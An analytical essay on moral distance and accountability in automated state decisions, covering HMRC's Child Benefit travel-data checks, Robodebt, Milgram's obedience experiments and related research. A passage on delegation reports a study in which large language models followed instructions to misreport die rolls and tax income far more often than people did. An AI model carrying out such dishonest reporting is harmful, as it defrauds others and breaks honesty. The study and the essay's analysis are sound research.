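# Moral distance and operator accountability in automated state decision systems

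## Automated decisions by the state and the people who operate them

Automated decision-making in government is the use of software to make or prepare decisions about people that officials once made themselves. Tax offices use it to assess returns, benefit agencies to find overpayments, care authorities to set levels of support, and armed forces to propose targets. The process usually still involves a person, called the operator, who enters data, reviews the output, signs the letter announcing the decision, or carries the decision out, but who did not commission or design the software.

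Operators sometimes pass on an output that is wrong, or that is lawful but cruel. The system may have made this easier to do, or made the error harder to notice, and either can happen without the other. An official may feel fully responsible for a decision and still miss the mistake in it, or may see the mistake and regard it as someone else's responsibility.

### One decision, from data to complaint

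HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. Claimants have to live in the United Kingdom, and some who move abroad never tell HMRC. The fullest account of its attempt to find them is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog.

The data came from airlines through the Home Office, the interior ministry. They record intended travel, so someone who books a flight and then cancels can appear to have left. The Home Office used a simple rule, matching the travel records against Child Benefit claims and listing the names of claimants who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks.

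In a 2024 pilot, experienced HMRC staff then checked the payroll tax system, PAYE, for signs that the people matched still had a job in Britain. They dropped 12% of the matches without contacting the claimant. For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC could not get the experienced staff it had planned on and used temporary staff instead. Managers judged the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the process. The match also now went back five years instead of one.

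When HMRC opened an enquiry, it stopped the family's payments and wrote to ask for proof of residence. The letter to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area was 14 pages long, with over 70 questions. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home overland through the Republic showed up as possible emigrants. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October and had handled over 22,500 calls by the following February. The Detail and the Guardian exposed the use of bookings that nobody had flown on, as The Detail recounts in *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. HMRC became aware of the effect of dropping the payroll check in mid-October, according to *Child Benefit*, a Treasury minister's written answer to Parliament (Tomlinson, 2026). HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of that month, brought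 back a simplified payroll check and let people confirm their eligibility by telephone.

Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, reported the outcome in a letter to a parliamentary committee that September. In about 23,700 closed cases, 14,400 claimants were eligible and 9,300 (39%) were not. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 were eligible. So the match found real overpayments, but it cut off more people who were entitled to the money than people who were not.

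Ministers answered to Parliament for a policy that they expected to save about £350 million over five years. Designers in two departments set up the match and decided what counted as a suspicious absence. Managers removed the payroll check. Front-line operators, many of them temporary, worked through the list, and reviewers weighed the evidence that claimants sent in. Most of the avoidable harm came from the managers' decision, which they made before operators opened any files in the rollout. The National Audit Office found that managers made the decision at an operational level, without a formal risk assessment, and that no single senior official was responsible for the exercise.

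### From the counter to the software

Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is the classic account of how officials worked before they worked from lists. His "street-level bureaucrats" are public workers, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and judges, who deal with citizens directly and have substantial discretion. Discretion is an official's authority to decide differently when the facts of a case call for it. Lipsky expected it to last, partly because much of this work is too complicated to reduce to a programme, and partly because people want the state to be compassionate about special circumstances as well as impartial. He also noticed that these officials have to deal in person with clients who get angry, ingratiate themselves or go sullen. This direct contact is the opposite of moral distance, which is separation from an affected person, by space, time, procedure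 or technology, that may weaken concern for them.

Officials who dealt with people in person could still treat them unfairly. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule to integrate its projects racially, which required staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many employees wanted to keep favouring elderly, poor white tenants, so they told the applicants they liked how to qualify as emergencies and found those applicants' files while other files stayed lost.

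Two decades after Lipsky's work, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described how computers had changed this kind of work in the Netherlands. Officials who awarded student grants had once known many of the students, and they could be kind or arbitrary. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Women received less because they could sew their own clothes. The office installed its first computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s officials could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they "merely pressed a button". A 1986 law then set out the assessment in great detail. Clerks typed in forms, the computer produced the decision, and a person considered the case only if the student objected. Later, applicants entered their own data,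 and the clerks' jobs began to disappear too.

Bovens and Zouridis call the three stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. Human involvement in individual cases is full in a street-level agency, partial in a screen-level one and absent in a system-level one. But somebody still has to turn the statute into software, which means deciding what vague terms mean and which exceptions count. System designers, legal staff and IT experts make these decisions, and on this account they now hold the discretion that the official at the counter used to hold. A Dutch administrative court rejected one of their choices, on how the grants software treated travel expenses.

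Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report in *Automated Discretion* that software alone settled 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and some 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. In both agencies, programmers had added to the systems for so long that even IT experts could no longer isolate the decision rules. They write that officials find it harder to empathise with hard cases, but that the prejudices of an individual official no longer affect who gets a benefit. The second point is sound for the bias of individual officials, but a bias in the rule itself would affect every applicant at once.

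Giest and Klievink (2022), in *More than a digital system*, read the research as showing that front-line discretion still exists but has moved to the exceptions, the cases that do not fit the criteria or need more information. They add that officials may decide these cases according to what they expect a superior or the system to confirm. This view is closer than it looks to that of Zouridis and colleagues, who also find people handling whatever the software rejects, but argue that software now selects which cases a person sees. Their argument concerns large agencies that apply detailed law to thousands of similar files, and they do not extend it to schools or social work.

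### Rules, scores and learned models

"Algorithm" covers several different things. One is the fixed rule, an instruction that a person wrote and that always gives the same answer for the same input. HMRC's 12-week threshold was a fixed rule. Dutch speeding fines also follow one, so driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit costs a set amount, whatever the circumstances.

A statistical risk score ranks people by how closely their recorded characteristics resemble those of past cases, such as fraud cases. Somebody has to choose the score above which an official investigates. A machine-learning system finds patterns in data without a person specifying them, and it may combine so many factors that nobody can readily explain why one claimant ranked above another. The categories overlap because developers now build many risk scores with machine learning.

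An operator, like anyone else with a copy of the statute, can check a fixed rule against it. A score is harder to dispute because it describes people who resemble the claimant, and it can be right about that group even if the claimant is an exception.

Several of the best-known scandals involved only simple rules, which is reason to doubt that opaque technology is the main source of harm. Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme, averaged a person's annual income over 26 fortnights and treated any mismatch with the earnings they had reported as proof of underreporting, according to *Artificial Administration in Action*, a post on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters. HMRC compared dates of travel. Clerks with paper files could have done either, though slowly and at great expense.

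### What the human in the process can do

Official assurances that "a human is involved" can refer to very different jobs. In some systems, a human must approve each decision before it takes effect. In others, the process continues unless somebody intervenes. For example, software might send out debt letters every night, and a supervisor could pull one from the batch. When no human is involved, an official first looks at a case because the citizen has complained. Dutch speeding fines have worked this way since 1990, when cameras and a computer network took over from police officers and prosecutors. Bovens and Zouridis note that the penalty notice at first did not even include the collection agency's telephone number.

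These are formal positions, and practice can differ greatly from them. The Dutch grants officials of the early 1980s had to approve every decision, but they did so by just pressing a button.

Override is the power of a person to replace a system's output with their own decision. It is easily confused with discretion, which depends on what the law lets an official take into account rather than on what the official can actually change. Before the 1990 reform, a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. After the reform, the law no longer allowed this, so adding an override button to the fines system would have made no difference because no official had the authority to use it.

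An operator may also have the power to override a machine's output and not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. HMRC's temporary staff sent letters to thousands of eligible families, but their managers had taken the main contrary evidence, the payroll record, out of the first stage of the work, so the staff could not have ignored it. Remedies for automation bias, perhaps training or more time per case, would have done little for them.

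Finally, accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. This condenses the definition in Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), in which an actor must explain and justify conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough on this view, because nobody in particular has to read it or respond. The consequences need not be formal punishment. Bovens includes public embarrassment, as well as ombudsmen, who often cannot impose sanctions but can get results.

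By this test, HMRC as an organisation was accountable. The House of Commons Treasury Committee called its approach cavalier in November 2025, according to the Public Accounts Committee's announcement of its own inquiry. It is much less clear that any person was accountable for removing the payroll check, because the exercise had no single senior owner.

### Two explanations

One explanation for why operators go along with outputs like these is that distance dulls their conscience. The operator sees a name on a list and never the parent whose rent money has stopped, so the act feels minor and nothing prompts a second look. There is a trace of this in HMRC's planning. HMRC recognised in its first equality assessment that the exercise would affect some eligible claimants, and described the effect on them as a small administrative burden.

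The rival explanation is that law, targets and hierarchy would have caused the harm with or without the machine. HMRC had a large savings estimate to meet and too few experienced staff, and its performance measures focused on compliance. Temporary workers followed the procedure they were given. Lipsky offers older evidence for this view, from offices where workers met their clients every day. Under heavy caseloads, these workers withdrew psychologically and denied having discretion even when they had it. Saying "It's the law" protected them from the client's demands and from their own sense of falling short. If workers detach themselves even from clients they meet in person, working through a screen cannot be the whole cause.

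Both explanations can be true of the same case. An agency short of money may stop meeting claimants because meetings are expensive, and the resulting distance may then cause harm of its own. But the explanations lead to different predictions. If distance matters in itself, officials under the same law and targets should approve more harm, or catch fewer errors, when they cannot see the person affected, and restoring contact should help. If the rival explanation is right, restoring contact will change little while the targets stay in place, and changing the rules or incentives should reduce the harm even if operators remain as remote as before.

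HMRC's second attempt changed both the procedure and the distance between staff and claimants, so it can't separate their effects. From March 2026, HMRC restored the payroll check at the start, gave claimants a month to reply before it stopped any money, and added follow-up calls with them. Marks reports that almost half of the closed cases turned out to be ineligible, against 39% in the first rollout. But HMRC had closed only about 650 of almost 4,100 new cases, and early closures are a poor guide because the ineligible share in the first rollout rose from 8% in December to 41% by February.

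## How distance from the person harmed can weaken moral restraint

HMRC changed its procedure and its contact with claimants at the same time, but an experimenter can keep the instructions the same and change only the victim's distance from the participant. Psychologists have run experiments of this kind since the early 1960s, and some recent ones put a machine between the participant and the dishonest or harmful act. The experiments are relevant to several theories that link distance to harm but explain the link differently.

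### Four theories of distance

In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman asked how a modern state had got so many ordinary employees to contribute to mass murder. Much of his answer concerns the way bureaucracies divide up work. Each employee does a small job that looks harmless on its own, such as drawing up a timetable or typing a list, and few of them see the result. They answer to a superior for doing the job correctly, and this technical responsibility draws their attention away from what the job is for. Bauman thought that moral concern comes from being close to another person, and that an organisation can therefore do cruel things without employing cruel people, as long as it keeps its employees away from those they affect.

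Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a German police battalion in occupied Poland whose men shot Jewish civilians at close range. Before the first massacre, only about a dozen of some 500 men accepted their commander's offer to excuse them. Browning also thinks the later killing was easier on the men because the work was divided, with the battalion mostly rounding people up for the trains and auxiliary units doing much of the shooting. This history suggests that distance makes taking part easier but isn't necessary for it, which supports only a weaker version of Bauman's theory.

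In the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory, people mostly refrain from harm because they would condemn themselves for it afterwards. Moral disengagement is his term for the mental steps by which people switch off their own moral standards while doing harm, and *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999) sets out eight of them. Two of the examples below come from Lipsky's officials and HMRC, and the others are invented.

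| Mechanism | What the person does | Example from a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Treats the harm as serving a good cause | "Every payment we stop protects the taxpayer" |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the harm a mild name | Staff call cutting off a family's income a "compliance intervention" |
| Advantageous comparison | Compares the harm with something worse | A wrongful suspension seems minor beside a prosecution |
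| Displacement of responsibility | Attributes the decision to an authority | "It's the law" |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the decision over many people | One clerk runs the match, another sends the letter, and a third stops the money |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Ignores the effects or plays them down | HMRC expected a small administrative burden for eligible claimants |
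| Dehumanisation | Stops seeing a person with feelings | Staff refer to claimants as "hits" |
| Attribution of blame | Holds the victim responsible | "They should have kept their payslips" |

Distance makes some steps of moral disengagement easier. An official who knows claimants only as rows in a spreadsheet can more easily dehumanise them and play down what happens to them. But moral justification also works face to face. In an experiment by Bandura, Underwood and Fromson (1975), participants set the strength of electric shocks for groups that made poor decisions. They chose stronger shocks if they had overheard a degrading description of the group, or if they thought the actual shock would be an average of several people's choices. The group was equally far away in every condition. Signs of moral disengagement in an office are therefore weak evidence that distance caused it.

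In *Creating Moral Buffers in Weapon Control Interface Design* (2004), the engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot Mary Cummings argued that a computer interface can serve as a "moral buffer", a layer between operator and act that lets the operator feel less responsible. Part of the effect is visual, since the operator sees an icon instead of a person. If the software also recommends what to do, the operator can treat the decision as the computer's. This could happen even in a benefits office where the claimant sits across the desk. Cummings drew on Milgram's experiments to make an argument about design, and did not test one interface against another.

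In *Moral Distance, AI, and the Ethics of Care* (2023), Carolina Villegas-Galaviz and Kirsten Martin argue that AI adds two kinds of distance. Distance of proximity is separation in space, time or culture, as when a developer abroad finishes a model years before a claimant feels its effects. Distance of bureaucracy comes from hierarchy, complicated procedures and general rules that hide a person's circumstances. Their argument is also conceptual. Its most useful feature is that it covers designers and managers as well as operators. At HMRC, for example, the managers who moved the payroll check were further from claimants than the people who answered the telephone.

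The theories also suggest different remedies. If Bauman is right, letting one official handle a case from start to finish would help, but this is expensive. If Cummings is right, an agency might get some of the benefit by redesigning the screen.

### Milgram moves the learner closer

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, are the best-known test of whether distance from the person harmed weakens moral restraint. An experimenter told a volunteer, the "teacher", to give a "learner" a memory test and punish each mistake with a stronger electric shock, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram ran 23 variations, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) checked the results against his handwritten data sheets.

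Four of the variations moved the learner progressively closer to the participant. With the learner silent in another room, 26 of 40 participants went to 450 volts. Hearing him protest through the wall made almost no difference, and 25 did. The largest drop, to 16, came when the learner was in the same room. The number fell to 12 when the participant had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate.

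The highest of these figures, 37 of 40 participants staying to the end, came from a variation of Milgram's experiment in which the participant only read out the test while an actor gave the shocks. The result fits Bauman's argument about the division of labour, but these participants also had a partner beside them who kept obeying, which may have encouraged them to continue. Kilham and Mann (1974) avoided this problem in an Australian version by giving every participant a partner, whether the participant passed on the experimenter's orders or carried them out. Of those who passed orders on, 54% continued to the maximum, compared with 28% of those who gave the shocks.

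A close relationship could also restrain participants without physical proximity. In one variation of Milgram's obedience experiments, the "learner" who appeared to receive the shocks was the participant's friend or relative. Only 3 of 20 participants continued to the maximum shock, even though the learner sat in another room.

Obedience also depended on the experimenter. When he left and gave his instructions from elsewhere, 9 of 40 participants went to 450 volts. When participants chose the shock level themselves, 1 of 40 did. Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of the variations, with 740 participants, and estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Features on the experimenter's side predicted obedience only slightly better than features on the learner's side, including his distance. Milgram's data therefore support the distance explanation and its rival about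 equally.

One weakness of Milgram's evidence is that he ran his variations one after another and did not assign people to them at random. SWPS University's *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* describes an experiment in which Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb randomly assigned 160 people in Poland to different conditions, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons. With the learner in the room, 57 of 80 participants obeyed every instruction, compared with 70 of 80 when he was elsewhere. With the experimenter in the room, 69 of 80 obeyed, compared with 59 of 80 when he was absent. The totals for these two comparisons differ by one person, so one count must be slightly off. Distance from the victim increased obedience in this experiment, but more than 70% of participants still obeyed with the learner in the room.

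Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) then tested a different kind of closeness in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*. Half of their 80 participants taught the learner the material before testing him, and the other half only tested him. Nine of the 40 who taught him refused to go on to 150 volts, compared with four of the 40 who only tested him. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the experimenter had to prod the teaching group significantly more often.

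### Whether participants thought anyone was hurt

The learner's screams in Milgram's obedience experiments were acted, and some participants may have guessed this. Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims*, describes a reanalysis by the historian Gina Perry and colleagues of 656 questionnaires that participants filled in afterwards. People who believed that the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. The team's paper, *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments*, also reports that participants who fully believed this gave weaker shocks on average in 18 of the 23 variations.

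Interviews recorded straight after the sessions support the same conclusion. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) reports on Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz's study of 91 of these interviews. Of the participants who had gone to the maximum shock, 72% said at least once that the learner had not really come to harm. One told the experimenter, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me."

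Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris defend Milgram in *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, published in Scientific American. They point out that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed in the shocks, that many were visibly distressed, and that in their reanalysis obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. This is hard to reconcile with Perry's result, though the difference may depend on whether people with some doubts count as believers. Participants who had gone up to 450 volts also had a good reason to say afterward that they never thought the shocks were real.

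The dispute matters for moral distance because an injury in another room is easier to doubt. Participants who could not see the learner may have cared just as much about suffering but been less sure that he was suffering. The man who assumed that somebody would have stopped him reasoned much like an official who assumes that the legal department has checked the software. If distance weakens restraint by hiding evidence of harm, an agency could correct for this by regularly telling operators what had happened to the claimants whose payments they had wrongly stopped, without arranging for them to meet. If distance weakens concern itself, such reports might do little. Milgram's experiments can't separate these two possibilities.

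### Obedience or commitment to a cause

Milgram thought his participants had entered an "agentic state", in which people see themselves as instruments of an authority and no longer feel fully responsible. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter's cause of advancing science. Their best evidence is how participants responded to the experimenter's standard prompts. Participants tended to go along with "The experiment requires that you continue", and typically refused when he told them they had no other choice. *Shock Treatment* reports a further test. Observers read descriptions of Milgram's variations and estimated how far each would make a person identify with the experimenter or with the learner. The more the estimates favoured the experimenter, the higher the obedience in that variation.

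This theory is consistent with distance having an effect, since bringing the learner closer could make a participant identify with him. But it also implies that an official who believes in the fight against benefit fraud might treat claimants harshly even face to face.

The direct evidence is mixed. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) ran an online imitation of Milgram's task. They told some people that it served neuroscience and others social science, expecting neuroscience to seem more like real science. The neuroscience group completed more trials in two experiments but not in a third. Grzyb and Dolinski cite work in which people obeyed just as much when the study was a marketing test, and they note that the "no choice" prompt contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave. In the interviews that Hollander and Turowetz analysed,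 fewer than a quarter of the obedient participants mentioned the importance of the experiment.

Sound recordings also cast doubt on identification with science as the main reason participants in Milgram's laboratory kept giving shocks. Petrova (2026) reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked 136 sessions against the five steps Milgram's procedure required for each shock. No fully obedient participant followed the procedure throughout. On average, these participants broke it in 48.4% of shock sequences, while those who eventually refused broke it in 30.6% of sequences before refusing. The obedient participants' most common violation was to read out the next question while the learner was screaming and could not have heard it. People devoted to a memory experiment would presumably have wanted him to hear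 the question, although stress could also explain the lapses. Some fraud investigators may still identify with their work in this way, since they, unlike Milgram's volunteers, chose it.

A simpler possibility is that people found it embarrassing to refuse. Grzyb and Dolinski cite a comparison of Milgram's variations in which an average of 54.61% of participants went to the end when stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter, compared with 11.25% when it did not. Operators may therefore be more willing to correct a case if they can do so quietly than if they have to argue with a manager first, however far away the claimant is.

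### Orders and remoteness tested separately

Milgram's experiments combined an authority's orders with distance from the victim. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), Emilie Caspar and colleagues studied orders given with the victim close by. Two participants sat facing each other and took turns. For a small payment, the one whose turn it was could press a key to give the other a painful shock or take some of her money. In some rounds the participant with the key chose freely, and in others the experimenter stood beside her and told her what to do.

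Each key press produced a tone a fraction of a second later, and participants estimated the delay. People usually perceive the gap between an action and its effect as shorter when the action is voluntary, so researchers use these estimates as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something oneself. Participants judged the gap to be longer under orders, and their brains responded less strongly to the tone. Orders therefore seem to have weakened the sense of agency even without distance, which favours the rival explanation. However, some psychologists think the estimates reflect perceived cause and effect and have little to do with intention. Caspar's team also did not show that a weaker sense of agency makes people do more harm.

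In *Technologically Facilitated Remoteness Increases Killing Behavior* (2017), Abraham Rutchick and colleagues had participants operate a machine that they believed was killing insects. Some were in the same room as the machine and others operated it over a video link. Those using the video link killed more. This is the most direct evidence that technical remoteness alone can loosen restraint. However, most people take the deaths of insects lightly, and the study is weak evidence about drone crews, who may watch one person for hours before a strike.

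### Delegating a dishonest report to a machine

The experiments so far varied where the victim was. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) varied how a person gives instructions to a machine. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, and a report of ten sixes earned 60. In the first study, with 597 participants, some reported the rolls themselves and the others had to leave the reporting to a machine.

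| How the participant reported | What the participant had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Enter each roll | About 95% |
| By rules | State which number the machine should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By training data | Pick one of three sets of example reports: honest, partly dishonest or always six | About 50% |
| By goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

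In a second study by the same team, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method was offered, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study.

The researchers' explanation is that someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie ("if the die shows 2, report 6"), while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. In *Tempted to cheat*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan calls this "moral wiggle room". The explanation is incomplete, because people who wrote rules also cheated more than people who reported the rolls themselves, which the researchers had not expected.

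The percentages probably overstate the differences between the methods. The dial had seven settings and the team counted only one as honest, so a participant who set it at random would have been counted as honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. A random choice among three datasets would be counted as honest 33% of the time. But the team also compared the size of the reported numbers, which avoids most of this problem, and the main findings held, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the gaps between them.

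In those two studies, the machines were simple programs that carried out whatever the participant had set. A third study used large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Its 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a model and another person, and asked for cheating about equally often from each. A fourth study replaced the die with a tax return whose proceeds went to the Red Cross. Participants in that study asked the machine for slightly more dishonesty, intending it to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for a human.

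The difference in compliance between people and models was much larger. People told to cheat fully did so only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though the researchers paid them to follow instructions. The models complied with about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the participant's instruction reduced the models' compliance most. General reminders about fairness had much less effect on three of the four models. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Their developers have since replaced them, so the exact rates are already out of date.

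Delegation can weaken moral restraint even when no machine is involved. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, a study from 2022, cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who could appoint someone to divide money for them tended to choose whoever would give away the least. In the 2022 study itself, however, groups that delegated to artificial agents behaved more cooperatively in a game where all members risk losing their money unless they contribute enough between them. Delegation probably weakens restraint mainly when it gives people an excuse for something they already want to do.

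Delegating a decision to a machine may not excuse a person in the eyes of others. In experiments reported in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged an unfair division of money even less appropriate when a machine made it on someone's behalf than when a human did. However, these experiments measured the opinions of onlookers, and a person who delegates may feel relieved of responsibility even if others disagree.

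In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, many of the people who received instructions refused to cheat. In a government agency, the person giving the instructions is usually a minister or senior manager who sets a savings target and leaves the method to others, and the operator is in the position of the people who received them. The experiments therefore suggest that automation can cause harm even if operators don't become callous, because when software replaces clerks, the agency loses those who would have refused.

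### From the laboratory to the office

Rahwan defends the die-roll and tax tasks as realistic because they predict dishonesty outside the laboratory, such as tax evasion. But a tax evader keeps the money, while an official who stops a family's benefit usually gains nothing directly. Milgram's participants dealt with one learner, who protested loudly, whereas an official may handle thousands of files over several years, and the wrong decisions look much like the right ones. Refusing is riskier in an office than in the laboratory because it can end a career, but officials also have colleagues who can refuse with them. When two partners defied the experimenter in one of Milgram's variations, only 4 of 40 participants went to the maximum shock.

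A bigger gap is that none of these experiments tested whether distance makes people catch fewer mistakes when they review decisions. They measured whether people would do something they had reason to think was wrong. The claim that distance weakens moral restraint therefore has fair experimental support, but showing that it stops operators from correcting errors needs other evidence, including the research on automation bias.

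Distance and delegation can change what people do. It is an inference that they explain what officials did in any particular scandal, and it assumes that the officials knew or suspected that people were coming to harm, that they could have acted, and that closer contact would have moved them to act. An agency's records can bear on each of these:

- **When operators learned of the harm.** Emails, call logs and complaints carry dates. If operators had no sign that decisions were wrong, distance may have hidden the harm from them, but it did not weaken their resistance to it.
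- **What operators could change.** Where nobody had the authority to override the output, a more troubled conscience would have made little difference to the claimant.
- **Differences between staff under the same rules.** If distance matters, staff who speak to claimants should query or override more decisions than colleagues who see only files. The comparison is most convincing when managers moved people between the two jobs for unrelated reasons, because sympathetic staff may seek out the work with more contact.
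- **Changes in contact or in the rules, one at a time.** A rise in wrongful decisions after an agency closed its counters would support the distance explanation only if the targets, the software and the caseload had stayed the same. A court ruling that changes the rule but not the contact tests the rival.
- **What people wrote at the time.** Euphemisms and blame in documents from before a scandal are better evidence of moral disengagement than explanations to an inquiry. Milgram's participants mostly told the interviewer straight afterwards that the learner had not really come to harm. According to Jarrett, when Milgram surveyed them weeks or months later, after he had explained the experiment's purpose, what stood out was how pleased they were to have helped science.

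## Removing the human check: Robodebt

Unusually many agency records of this kind are available for Robodebt, the scheme through which the Australian government raised welfare debts from averaged incomes between 2015 and 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, took evidence from ministers, executives and front-line staff and obtained many of their emails. The Department of Human Services (DHS) devised the scheme and ran Centrelink, the service that pays benefits. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy and the law behind it.

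### How DHS raised a debt

Under Australian law, the benefit a person can receive in a fortnight depends on their income in that fortnight. Recipients declared their earnings to DHS as they went along, while employers told the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) what they had paid each employee over the year. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the Commission's account of what DHS did with the two sets of figures:

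1. Software compared the ATO's figures with the earnings that recipients had declared. For the first three years under review, starting with 2010–11, this produced 866,857 possible overpayments.
2. DHS wrote to the recipient about the discrepancy and asked them to explain it online.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the discrepancy or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period.
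4. In any fortnight where the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit, the software counted the difference as an overpayment. DHS demanded the total and could add a 10% penalty, which it called a "recovery fee".
5. DHS deducted the money from the person's current benefit or, if they no longer received one, told them to arrange repayments. It could also take their tax refund or send in debt collectors.

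A simplified example shows how this could produce a false debt. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar earned above that. Someone earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full benefit. They then find a job at $2,000 a fortnight, stop claiming, and work for the other 13 fortnights of the year.

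The employer reports $26,000 to the ATO, which averages $1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. That is $900 more than a recipient can earn before the benefit is reduced, so the benefit should apparently have been $450 lower each fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $0 | $2,000 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received | $500 | None |
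| Benefit due on actual income | $500 | None |
| Benefit due on averaged income | $50 | No claim |
| Apparent overpayment | $450 | None |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to $5,850, and the penalty would bring it to $6,435. The person owes nothing.

The software often averaged income over the employment dates the employer had supplied, not over the full year. With the correct start date, it would have put all $26,000 into the last 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers' dates could be wrong, and a casual worker's pay could vary a lot within one job. Averaging could also miss a real debt. If someone on the same benefit all year earned $2,600 in a single fortnight and hid it, their income would average $100 a fortnight, exactly the amount they could earn without losing any benefit, although DHS had overpaid them by $500.

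DHS had evidence of the problem before Robodebt began. In a 2014 internal analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff had calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). In mid-2015, DHS piloted the process on 2,600 recipients, and about 60% did not respond, far more than planners had assumed. DHS would average the income of anyone who did not respond, so the Commission concluded that about 60% of the planned interventions would probably lead to inaccurate debts. Officials drafted a briefing on the pilot for the head of DHS, but a general manager advised that it would not go to her.

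### The check that DHS removed

Before Robodebt, a discrepancy was a reason to investigate. A compliance officer contacted the recipient, reviewed the file and could use legal powers to get records from the employer. Officers averaged a person's income relatively seldom, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been regular. In the example above, one call to the employer could have established when the job began.

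DHS passed this work to the recipient. People had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, though they had been given no reason to expect this. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that the letters gave no telephone number for certain periods and did not explain how DHS had calculated a debt. A recipient's word counted for little. InDaily's *Robodebt victims had 'ice cube's chance in hell' with Centrelink* (2023) quotes Holmes as saying at a hearing that a statement that someone had declared their income correctly "wouldn't have stood an ice cube's chance in hell" against the program.

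Officers had been reviewing about 20,000 discrepancies from each year's data. Automation was meant to make as many interventions in a week as DHS had usually made in a year, Information Age reports, and by late 2016 the department was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. The first 866,857 discrepancies would have taken 43 years to work through at the old rate, compared with 43 weeks at the new one. In the end, the government raised debts of $1.76 billion against 443,000 people, according to The Canberra Times.

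The New Daily's *Call for debt collectors to pay up as Robodebt fallout grows* (2023) reports that three private firms earned $11.6 million for pursuing nearly 300,000 of these debts and recovered little more than 10 cents in the dollar. Their employees were also operators, but they had no part in calculating the debts.

DHS introduced the new rules in July 2015, a year before the online system, and had staff apply them by hand while it built the software. It later restored some of the manual work.

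| Period | What staff did | Use of averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | Investigated discrepancies and could ask employers for records | Seldom, usually with the recipient's agreement |
| July 2015 to July 2016 | Applied the new rules by hand | Rose dramatically |
| July 2016 to February 2017 | Took little part in the calculation, which the online system made | Automatic unless DHS accepted other information |
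| February 2017 to November 2019 | Carried out a manual step before DHS averaged an income | In 52% to 66% of debts from 2017–18 onwards |

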